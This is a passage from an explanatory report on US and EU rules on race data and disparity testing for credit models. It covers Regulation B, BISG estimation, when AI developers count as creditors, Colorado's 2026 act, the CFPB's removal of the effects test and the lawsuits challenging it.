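| Mortgages: 1,000 high scores, 100 low | 10% | 40% | 71% | 94% | 0.76 |
| Personal loans, using the mortgage shares: 1,000 high, 1,000 low | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Personal loans, if the true low-score share is 60% | 10% | 60% | 14% | 69% | 0.21 |

Using the uncorrected mortgage ratio would badly understate the disparity. The correction in the second row gets much closer, but it assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to be Black whichever loan they want. The third row shows the result if that assumption is wrong. A real model has many inputs, so the bank would need to assume this of people who match on every input. It cannot check the assumption without knowing the race of its personal-loan applicants.

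Errors in predicting default may not carry over from one type of loan to another either. Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understate Black borrowers' risk in the general population. They note that two studies of mortgages found a similar pattern, but Blattner and Nelson found no such error among mortgage applicants. A bank that sees no error in its mortgage files therefore can't assume that its personal-loan model is equally accurate.

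Lenders could also use mortgage data to measure how far BISG misstates racial gaps and correct their BISG results for other loans, but the error can change direction between products. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which BISG overstated the gaps, and the small-business loan study described earlier, in which BISG understated them. A correction based on those mortgages would have lowered the small-business estimate, which was already too low.

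Even within mortgages, a result for one outcome may not hold for another. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in what borrowers pay. A bank that tested only approvals would miss the racial gaps in pricing.

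## Does the ban bind the developer of an AI system?

The collection ban binds creditors, so it covers a developer only if the developer counts as one. A lender that builds its own model clearly does, and a fintech company that approves loans for a partner bank almost certainly does. A vendor that only sells scores probably doesn't, and neither does the maker of a general-purpose model. But developers that aren't creditors often lack race data too, because they get most of their data from lenders that the ban covers.

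### Who counts as a creditor?

In § 1002.2(l) of Regulation B, the CFPB defines a creditor as a person that regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms of the credit, in the ordinary course of its business. A "person" can be a company or a government body but not a piece of software, so the legal question is always whether the company that developed a model is a creditor.

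The definition of a creditor extends beyond the company named on the loan contract. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* (Federal Reserve, edition in force since July 2026) applies the term to everyone who takes part in the credit decision, even if the borrower does not first owe them the money. That may include a company that influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan. Ally fits this description because it told car dealers the minimum interest rate at which it would buy each loan.

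The definition has two limits. First, a company that regularly refers applicants to lenders but takes no part in credit decisions, as some car dealers and estate agents do, is a creditor only for the general rules against discrimination and discouragement in § 1002.4. The ban on asking about race is in § 1002.5, so on a plain reading it does not cover such a company. Second, a company is not responsible as a creditor for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved in the transaction.

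### Four developers

The table applies the definition to four kinds of developer. Only the first answer follows directly from the text.

| Developer | Does the ban bind it? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lender that builds its own model | Yes | Settled by the definition |
| Vendor that sells scores to lenders | Probably not, if the lender makes the decision | Inference |
| Fintech that approves loans for a partner bank | Almost certainly | Inference, but close to the text |
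| Maker of a general-purpose model that a lender uses | Very probably not | Inference |

A lender's data scientists work for a creditor, so the ban on asking about race applies to them as it does to loan officers. They could ask past applicants their race only as part of a self-test. Moving the team into a separate company would probably not avoid the ban if that company asked applicants their race at the lender's request, because the lender would still be asking through someone else.

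The vendor's best argument comes from the rules on credit scoring. Section 1002.2(p)(2) lets a creditor use a scoring system "obtained from another person", which implies that the supplier is normally not the creditor. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* makes the creditor responsible for validating the system on its own data, even if the system was built from several lenders' records. This validation tests whether the scores still predict repayment, not whether they are racially biased.

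The comment about loan buyers supports the opposite view. If a company can become a creditor by saying which loans it would buy, a vendor whose score determines the outcome of most applications might become one too. The analogy seems weak for an ordinary score, because a loan buyer decides which loans it wants, while the vendor estimates a risk and the lender chooses the cut-off and the price. If supplying influential information were enough to make a company a creditor, every credit bureau and property appraiser would be one.

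The analogy is stronger for a vendor that makes more of the credit decision. Suppose two vendors supply the same model. The first reports that an applicant has an 8% chance of default, and the lender approves her because its own limit is 10%. The second vendor chooses the 10% limit itself, adjusts it as the economy changes, and returns an approval with an interest rate. The second vendor is setting the terms of credit, and it is hard to describe as a mere supplier if the lender never overrides it.

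A vendor outside the ban could gather race data in ways that a lender could not. For example, it could recruit volunteers to share their credit files and state their race, then compare the model's scores across groups. It still could not sell lenders a score that used race as an input, because § 1002.6 would bar lenders from using such a score.

The vendor's reasons for choosing an input may also matter to its clients. Under the 2026 commentary, a neutral criterion can be unlawful if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and was "designed or applied" with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that basis. The word "designed" suggests a lender could face legal trouble over a score it bought in good faith if the vendor had chosen an input as a stand-in for race. A careful lender would ask the vendor why it included each unusual input.

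A fintech that partners with a bank is easier to classify as a creditor. In a typical partnership, the bank makes the loan in its own name, while the fintech runs the website, assesses applicants with its own model and often buys the loan soon afterward. The fintech therefore regularly takes part in credit decisions, whatever its contract with the bank calls it. ECOA's definition of a creditor, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also includes anyone who "regularly arranges" for credit. A promise to buy the loans would strengthen the case that the fintech is a creditor. The bank is a creditor too, so neither company may ask about race unless an exception applies.

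A fintech that only advertises loans and forwards applications to banks is in a different position from one that makes credit decisions, because the banks decide. Many companies do some of both, and one that screens out applicants before forwarding the rest is arguably already deciding who gets credit.

The maker of a general-purpose model is furthest from meeting the definition. A lender might use a large language model to summarise bank statements or recommend a decision, but the lender writes the instructions and decides what to do with the output. The maker sells the same model to hospitals, retailers and schools, and may not know that a particular request concerns a loan. But if the maker also sold a finished product that approved loan applications, it would be in much the same position as the second vendor above.

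### Asking on a lender's behalf

Loan brokers often deal with an applicant before any lender does. A CFPB comment to § 1002.5 allows "persons such as loan brokers and correspondents" to collect race data that they could not otherwise collect, in order to provide it to a creditor that is subject to HMDA, Section 1071 or another law requiring data collection. A correspondent is a company that makes loans and sells them to a larger lender. Under this comment, a broker may ask about race when taking a mortgage application for a HMDA lender, but could not rely on the comment when taking a car loan application.

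The comment implies that the ban would otherwise apply to these brokers, but the definition of a creditor appears to exclude companies that only make referrals. The comment may have been written out of caution, or because many brokers also help set the terms of a loan, which would make them full creditors. Either way, an online loan marketplace would be taking a risk if it asked every visitor's race on the theory that it only makes referrals.

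The comment probably covers software companies too, since the words "such as" make brokers and correspondents only examples. A company that runs a mortgage lender's online application form could then collect the answers and pass them to the lender. It is less clear that the company could keep a copy to test its own credit model, because the comment covers data collected to provide it to the lender.

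### Why a vendor may still have no race data

A vendor usually builds and tests its model on its clients' records. Car lenders do not collect data on applicants' race, so they cannot pass it on to a vendor. A vendor might get race data from mortgage clients, but results for mortgage applicants may not hold for people who want a car loan or a credit card.

A lender's contract with a vendor can be a further obstacle. It might allow the vendor to use the lender's applicant records only to build and maintain that lender's model, which would rule out combining them with other clients' records to study bias. Privacy law is one reason for such terms. The federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act limits how financial companies share customers' personal information, and § 1002.5(a) leaves privacy laws in force even where Regulation B would permit a question.

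Lenders may also remove names and street addresses before they send a file. This is good security practice, and a conventional credit model needs neither. But the vendor then cannot use BISG to estimate race. If the file still includes zip codes, the vendor can make a cruder estimate from the area. If the file contains only financial information, the usual methods of estimating race do not work.

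A lender could solve this by estimating race itself and giving the vendor only the totals for each group. The vendor would depend on the lender to do this work and to share results that might embarrass them both. The vendor would also have to separate the effect of its score from that of each client's policy. In the invented example below, two lenders buy the same score and have identical pools of 100 Black and 100 white applicants, but choose different cut-offs.

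| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A approves scores of 700 or more | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Lender B approves scores of 650 or more | 70 | 85 | 0.82 |

The score would fail the 80% rule at lender A and pass it at lender B. A vendor that advertised a single ratio for its product would mislead at least one of them. Pooling the two lenders' figures would not necessarily help, because pooled results can show a racial gap even if no client has one, as in the House staff's example of the two car dealers.

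Model builders inside a lender can face a similar barrier if a separate team holds the demographic data and the test results. An outside vendor has to get the same information from its client under a contract, and the client sometimes also buys from the vendor's competitors.

### Developers in other fields

Companies that build software for hiring, tenant screening or advertising face no equivalent of the credit ban, but many still lack race data. Bogen and colleagues found in 2020 that technology platforms and vendors rarely received clear guidance about when to collect or infer it. Avoiding the data was easiest, because it might cause controversy or reveal disparities that would be hard to fix. A company that seemed to invade people's privacy could also expect bad publicity and perhaps a regulator's attention. The study reviewed laws and company practices but did not survey developers,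 so it is better evidence of why companies avoid the data than of how many do.

The examples Bogen and colleagues give suggest that companies will collect or infer people's characteristics when they have a strong enough reason. LinkedIn already inferred its members' gender for advertising, and it used the same inferences to make each page of a recruiter's search results reflect the gender balance of the whole pool of candidates. Facebook promised, in a settlement with civil rights groups, to study bias in its algorithms. Bogen and colleagues thought this would probably be impossible unless Facebook collected or inferred its users' characteristics. LinkedIn, Facebook and Airbnb were each under pressure from lawsuits, bad publicity or both.

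Liability can encourage a developer to test its system or discourage it from doing so. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, reports that the department had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithmic tenant-screening services. This was the government's legal argument at the time, not a court's ruling. If it is right, a screening company could be sued over its own product, which is a good reason to look for problems early. But a test that finds a disparity could become evidence against the company, and Regulation B's privilege for self-tests protects only creditors.

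The same statement mentions that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. A developer unsure whether it may hold race data could therefore fear losing the model as well as the data. That fear is more reasonable if the data is used in training than if it is kept in a separate file only for testing, but a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on the distinction.

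### Can privacy law make room for testing?

Privacy laws often give race extra protection as sensitive data, for instance by requiring a person's consent before a company may use it. Bogen and colleagues warn that such rules can stop well-meaning companies from collecting the data they need to find and fix bias. They point to an express exception for bias testing in the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, a 2019 federal bill that did not become law.

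Some state laws partly address the problem. Maryland's 2024 privacy law forbids companies to use personal data in ways that unlawfully discriminate, but makes an exception for self-testing to prevent or reduce discrimination. However, it also limits the collection of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, and collecting data for a bias test does not clearly meet that standard.

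California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, give some companies a reason to test AI tools for bias. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business covered by the state's privacy law must generally let people opt out of significant automated decisions or appeal to a human. The requirement does not apply to a tool used only to assess a person's ability for hiring or admission, if the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A business using this exception would presumably need evidence that its tool met that condition, and might ask the vendor for it. The rules also cover lending, but lenders cannot use the exception.

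The California rules also apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if an employee who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Many lenders that use a model only to advise an underwriter would therefore not be covered.

### What does Colorado ask of developers?

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, but repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk notes that it drops the old law's mandatory risk-management programmes, mandatory impact assessments and duty of reasonable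 care.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and insurance. It distinguishes "developers", which supply the technology, from "deployers", which use it. A credit-score vendor that does business in Colorado would normally be a developer, and its client a deployer. A lender that builds a model only for its own use is a deployer but not a developer.

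A developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- a description of the categories of data used to train it, to the extent known
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review where that applies
- the information the deployer needs to explain an adverse decision to the person affected

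The developer must also tell deployers about material updates and keep records for at least three years. These duties apply only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for use in such decisions.

Nothing in this list requires the developer to test for bias. The duty to disclose covers only "known" limitations and risks. A developer that has never compared its model's results by race does not know of any racial disparity, so it has none to disclose. A competitor that tested its model and found a disparity would probably have to tell its clients. Considered alone, the disclosure duty therefore slightly favours a developer that hasn't tested.

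The law's liability provisions, however, give developers more reason to check their models. A developer can be held liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for a decision that its system materially influenced, provided the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, so a vendor can no longer shift the whole risk to its clients. But the law creates no new right for individuals to sue, so the incentive depends on the strength of the existing anti-discrimination laws.

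The state attorney general enforces the disclosure duties. Until 2030, developers generally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

While preparing rules under the act, the attorney general asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing they had done, including the methods and results, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) did not list this among developers' duties. Under the draft, a developer should explain how to monitor the system, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate. A car lender that followed those instructions would still not know its applicants' race. Regulation B lets a lender collect race if a state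 law requires it, but Colorado's new law does not require it.

The act excludes chatbots and similar general-purpose technology if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way. A company is also not a developer if someone else builds its component into a decision system without the company's knowledge.

The August draft addresses companies in the middle of the supply chain, such as one that builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers. The company must obtain the model makers' documentation as far as possible and pass it on to customers that will use the application for consequential decisions. But a model maker that never offered its model for lending may have had no duty to write such documentation. A lender that buys the application could then receive very little information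 about how the underlying model treats different groups.

The rules were still not final in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that a revised draft of October 6 kept the January 1 start date. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber wanted companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules were published, because a statement about enforcement priorities does not bind the state.

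### The European Union's permission

The European Union restricts race data more broadly than the US does, but it expressly makes an exception for finding bias. Its general privacy law, the GDPR, forbids organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The restriction covers inferring and storing the data as well as asking for it, so a European lender could not avoid it by estimating race from surnames. Sex is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, which is partly why European lenders can collect it more easily.

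Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the developer of a high-risk AI system to process these specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, apart from those used to detect fraud. The developer must meet several conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
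2. The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents who has access.
4. It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them see the data.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

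In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to companies that use AI systems, such as lenders, and to systems that are not high-risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a company that wants to rely on the permission should check the amended text rather than the 2024 version.

The 2024 permission explicitly lets the developer hold race data and specifies how it may use them, whereas in the United States Regulation B restricts the lender and does not mention developers. A European vendor still has to find people willing to state their race, and the fourth condition makes it difficult for one company to collect the answers and another to run the test.

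## Does anyone still have to test credit models for racial disparities?

No general federal rule requires a lender to test its credit model for racial disparities, and none did before 2026. Lenders tested their models largely because an unjustified racial disparity could expose them to disparate impact claims. In April 2026 the CFPB declared that ECOA does not allow such claims. Mortgage lenders can still face them under the Fair Housing Act, and other lenders can under some state laws. A lender that offers only credit cards or car loans, in a state without such a law, now has much less legal reason to test.

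### What the CFPB changed

The CFPB's rule, published on April 22, 2026, took effect on July 21. Until then, § 1002.6(a) of Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to a creditor's "determination of creditworthiness". It cited ECOA's legislative history and two Supreme Court employment cases, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975). In *Griggs*, the Court ruled that an employer could not require a diploma or test scores that excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to the job.

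The old commentary adapted this test to credit. A lender could defend a practice with a disparate impact on the ground that it met a legitimate business need and that no less disparate practice could reasonably meet that need equally well. Lenders therefore had good reason to measure disparities and look for alternatives before anyone sued.

The CFPB deleted that language and added a sentence beginning "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Disparate treatment and the deliberate use of a neutral input as a stand-in for race remain illegal, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out.

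The CFPB did not amend § 1002.5, which contains the ban on asking applicants their race. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the rule, lists that section among the parts left unchanged. So the rule removed a reason to test without making testing easier for lenders that still want to.

Some industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The agency declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to interpret other laws. But it did not forbid the practice, so lenders can presumably keep using BISG for testing.

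The rule does not cover every creditor. The Federal Reserve still writes the ECOA regulation for most dealers that mainly sell and service cars, but the finance companies that buy those dealers' loans generally follow the CFPB's version.

### Does ECOA's wording exclude disparate impact?

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other listed traits. The CFPB mainly argues that these words concern a lender's motives, not the results of its policies. It relies on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and if reading it that way fits the law's purpose. ECOA has no phrase like those in the main employment law, which forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, or the Fair Housing Act, which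 makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

The CFPB's best comparison is the federal law on age discrimination at work. One provision of that law forbids discrimination because of age, while the next also mentions practices that adversely affect workers. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims only under the second provision, and the CFPB argues that ECOA resembles the first.

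Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, is harder for the CFPB to explain. It forbids a business "to discriminate against any person" in a loan's availability or terms because of race. It has no phrase about effects, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this holding and that nearby text supported it. The same section lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. ECOA has no such exemption, which is a real difference, but the CFPB's reading would still give different meanings to two lending laws with very similar central wording.

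Consumer advocates who opposed the change also argued that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* (see, for example, *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule*, 2025). The CFPB replied that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" without any apparent distinction. This seems right, so the phrase is weak evidence for either side.

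The advocates' argument from ECOA's section on punitive damages is stronger. That section requires courts to consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional", which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads this as referring to degrees of intent, such as the difference between purposeful and knowing conduct. That reading is possible, but the phrase could also cover violations that involve no intent at all.

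ECOA lets lenders ask about marital status, age and public assistance income, but only for specified purposes. One commenter argued that if Congress had cared only about intentional discrimination, it would have had no reason to exclude other, neutral purposes. The CFPB replied that asking about a protected trait is not neutral, because the question is direct evidence that the lender may have considered the answer. This view helps explain why an agency intent on deregulation would leave the collection ban in place.

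The legislative history favours the effects test. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The CFPB acknowledged this evidence but gave it little weight, because Congress enacted the statute's text and not the report. Some of the rule's supporters added that the report came two years after Congress wrote the original ban on discrimination. But Congress re-enacted all of ECOA in 1976, in the same law that added race to the ban, so the report described a text that Congress was about to pass again.

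### How had courts read it?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and the CFPB counts only four federal appeals courts that have addressed the question:

| Appeals court | Year | Position on disparate impact under ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit | 1982 | Allowed it, with limited discussion |
| Fifth Circuit | 1987 | Allowed it, but the Supreme Court vacated the decision on other grounds |
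| Sixth Circuit | 2005 | Assumed it without deciding |
| D.C. Circuit | 2006 | Assumed it without deciding, and noted the lack of effects-based language |

Several district courts have also accepted such claims, and one commenter told the CFPB that no court had ruled otherwise. But according to the CFPB, neither of the two appeals courts that allowed the claims analysed the statute's text, which the Supreme Court has since emphasised.

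Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's interpretation. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. A borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's view. One industry commenter cited *Loper Bright* when it asked the CFPB to delete the effects test without adding a sentence rejecting the test.

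Even a borrower who won that argument might not recover anything. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a loan it refused after July 21, 2026 would almost certainly raise this defence. The borrower could reply that the new rule only describes the statute and doesn't tell lenders to do anything, and it is unclear who would win.

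### The federal retreat

The CFPB's rule carries out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", and the CFPB cited it as the reason for re-examining Regulation B. The agency told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intent to discriminate, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

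In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can enforce ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims under federal anti-discrimination law (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Both the CFPB and the FTC could previously act against an online lender with no bank licence, but neither now plans to check whether such a lender's model has an unjustified racial gap.

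An emphasis on direct evidence especially favours lenders that use models. Training a model does not produce anything like the incriminating email a loan officer might write about an applicant's race, and the developers may not know that the model disadvantages anyone.

A later administration could reverse these policies. ECOA generally allows lawsuits for five years after a violation, so regulators appointed by the next president could still challenge a loan refusal from 2026. The good-faith defence would make an ECOA case over that refusal difficult, but it would not protect the lender under other laws.

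### The lawsuits against the rule

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, a California advocacy group, filed the first case in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that the change would reverse decades of protections and open the door to discrimination (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, as defendants.

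Two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the advocacy groups as plaintiffs. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) describes both as fair lending compliance companies. They stand to lose business if lenders stop testing, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. That potential loss may also help them show that the rule harms them, which a plaintiff must do before a federal court will hear the case.

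According to NCLC, the plaintiffs argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that Vought lacks the authority to act as director. They also contend that the CFPB analysed the rule's costs and benefits inadequately, failed to convene a required panel on small businesses, and gave the public only 32 days to comment, over a holiday. The CFPB says people had enough time, citing the roughly 64,500 comments it received, most of them opposed.

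The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it took effect on schedule. The case is before Judge Beryl Howell, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The suit challenges the same three parts of the rule as the first (disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs). The first case was still under way then, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

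A victory for either group would not necessarily settle whether lenders can face disparate impact claims under ECOA. A judge who found the cost analysis inadequate could strike down the rule without interpreting the statute. That would normally restore the old text, but the CFPB could reissue the rule with a better analysis, and its examiners could keep ignoring disparate impact in the meantime.

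### Which laws still cover a racial gap?

A lender that rejects everyone with an unpaid phone bill in collections may have no racial motive but also no real need for the rule. If so, whether anyone can challenge the resulting racial gap depends on the type of loan and the state.

| Law | Loans covered | Is an unjustified gap enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | No, according to the CFPB; the Supreme Court has not decided |
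| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Yes |
| Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Contracts and property, including loans | No, the plaintiff must prove intent |
| State law | Varies | Yes in some states |

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and other loans secured by one. NCLC says these include home equity lines and second mortgages. A successful plaintiff can recover compensation, punitive damages and legal fees. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but it cannot overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Act.

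Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many of these cases under the current policy, which leaves most of them to private plaintiffs and states. Courts have slowed parts of the federal retreat. *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the government failed to end a settlement with the bank over redlining, the practice of avoiding loans in minority neighbourhoods. Opponents of ending it had argued that millions of dollars promised for mortgage subsidies remained unspent. *Judge blocks HUD overhaul of fair housing grants* (Williams, 2026) reports that later in August a judge found HUD had not justified its overhaul of a long-standing fair housing grant programme. Neither decision requires anyone to test a model, but the first shows that a lender cannot count on a change of government to release it from a settlement.

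Mortgage lenders therefore still have a strong reason to test, and they already have the data. Outsiders can check the public part of that data for racial disparities, so a lender that doesn't test may learn about one from someone else.

### State law

According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, and the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are particularly strong. But a state may forbid credit discrimination without recognising disparate impact, so a lender has to check each state's regulations and court decisions. State courts can interpret their own statutes without following the CFPB.

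New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders by letter that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful under the state's fair lending law. In May 2026, Maryland passed a bill that added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

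On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on civil rights law in lending, housing, employment, education and health care. According to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), the guidance affirms that federal and state protections remain enforceable and that the attorneys general will continue to enforce them. Lenders can learn from such guidance where the risk of enforcement is highest, though it does not create new duties.

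In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI credit models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the state claimed put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest agreed to adopt written policies and stronger oversight for its models. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations or on whether failing to test a model is itself illegal. Still, other lenders in the state now know that the attorney general may ask for test results.

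These state laws can affect loans elsewhere. A card company that uses one model nationwide has to make sure it complies with New York law, and testing the whole model would often be simpler than maintaining a separate version for New Yorkers. An anonymous commenter told the CFPB that, for similar reasons, the rule was unlikely to change banks' compliance programmes much. This prediction is more plausible for a national bank than for a small lender in a single state, because the small lender's reason to test depends heavily on which state it operates in.

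### Testing for disparate treatment

Every lender still has to avoid disparate treatment, and some racial comparisons help detect it. Suppose a model rejects 500 applicants with nearly identical scores, 400 white and 100 Black, and loan officers can override the rejections. The officers approve 48 of the white applicants (12%) and 3 of the Black applicants (3%). The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lender should find out whether the officers had legitimate reasons, because a plaintiff could use the same figures as evidence that they treated Black applicants worse.

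No one can make such exceptions when a model is fully automated, so the question becomes why the developers chose each input. If an input greatly reduces approvals for Black applicants but barely improves the model's predictions, and nobody can explain why it is there, a plaintiff could argue that someone chose it as a stand-in for race. A lender that tests each input for both effects can find such inputs and either remove them or record a good reason for keeping them.

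Lenders have a narrower reason to test under disparate treatment than they had under the old effects test. If an input predicts default well and the developers chose it for that purpose, a large racial gap does not violate ECOA as the CFPB reads it. The lender also does not have to look for an equally good model with a smaller gap.

Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance alone is not enough to establish disparate treatment, but the agency left that question to the courts. A lender therefore cannot assume that a large unexplained gap carries no legal risk now that the effects test is gone.

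### Why a lender may prefer not to know

A test can create evidence against the lender that runs it. The self-test privilege does not cover ordinary analysis of existing loan files, so a plaintiff or regulator may be able to obtain the results unless another protection applies, such as attorney-client privilege. A lender that finds a disparity and does nothing is also in a worse position than one that never looked. A plaintiff can ask why the lender kept a harmful input after learning of its effect, though knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

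A simple formula shows when a lender that cares only about cost would test:

p × d × L > T + p × (F + r × K)

Here p is the chance that the model has an unlawful disparity, d is the chance that someone else would prove it if the lender did not test, and L is what the lender would then lose. T is the cost of the test, and F is the cost of fixing the model. Finally, r is the chance that a plaintiff obtains the test results and wins a claim over loans made before the fix, and K is what that would cost the lender.

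Suppose p is 10%, L is $20 million, T is $200,000 and F is $1 million. If the results are certain to stay private, testing costs an expected $300,000 and is worthwhile only if d is above 15%. If there is a 40% chance of losing $5 million because of the results, the expected cost rises to $500,000 and d has to be above 25%.

| Chance that someone else proves the disparity | Expected loss without a test | Test if results stay private? | Test if results may be used against the lender? |
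|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $600,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | $400,000 | Yes | No |
| 10% | $200,000 | No | No |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the April rule and the lack of privilege reinforce each other. When federal examiners stop looking for disparate impact, d falls, and the risk that testing creates evidence matters more. The collection ban lowers d further, because outsiders have no public race data on credit card or car loan applicants.

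The CFPB expects some lenders to respond this way. It lists the time and money lenders spend on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models for potential disparate-impact risks" among the likely savings from its rule. It had no data to estimate the total and acknowledged that other laws would limit the savings. It also conceded that, without the effects test, lenders may turn down some borrowers more often or charge them more. A consumer advocate objected that the CFPB could not both promise savings and claim that other laws would keep lenders' behaviour the same. Both can happen, but mostly at different lenders, because a mortgage company has to keep testing while a car lender in a state without a disparate impact law can stop.

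The CFPB and some of its critics agree that lenders have a commercial reason to study their policies, since a lender loses money when it turns away good borrowers. That reason applies when a model misjudges a group's risk. The online platform that Coots and colleagues studied overestimated women's risk, and a lender could win customers by correcting such an error. But the platform also underestimated Black borrowers' risk, so correcting that error would have raised their prices.

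Lenders have no commercial reason to test for disparities when a model is accurate but still produces a large racial gap. A second model might be equally profitable and approve more Black applicants, but the lender would gain nothing by searching for it. The old effects test gave lenders a reason to search, because a plaintiff who found the second model first could use it to win the case.

Regulators can weaken the incentive not to know by penalising lenders that fail to test. Massachusetts took a step in that direction by including the lack of testing in its allegations against Earnest. Under the formula, a penalty of more than $300,000 for not testing would make testing worthwhile in every row of the table, even if the results could be used against the lender.

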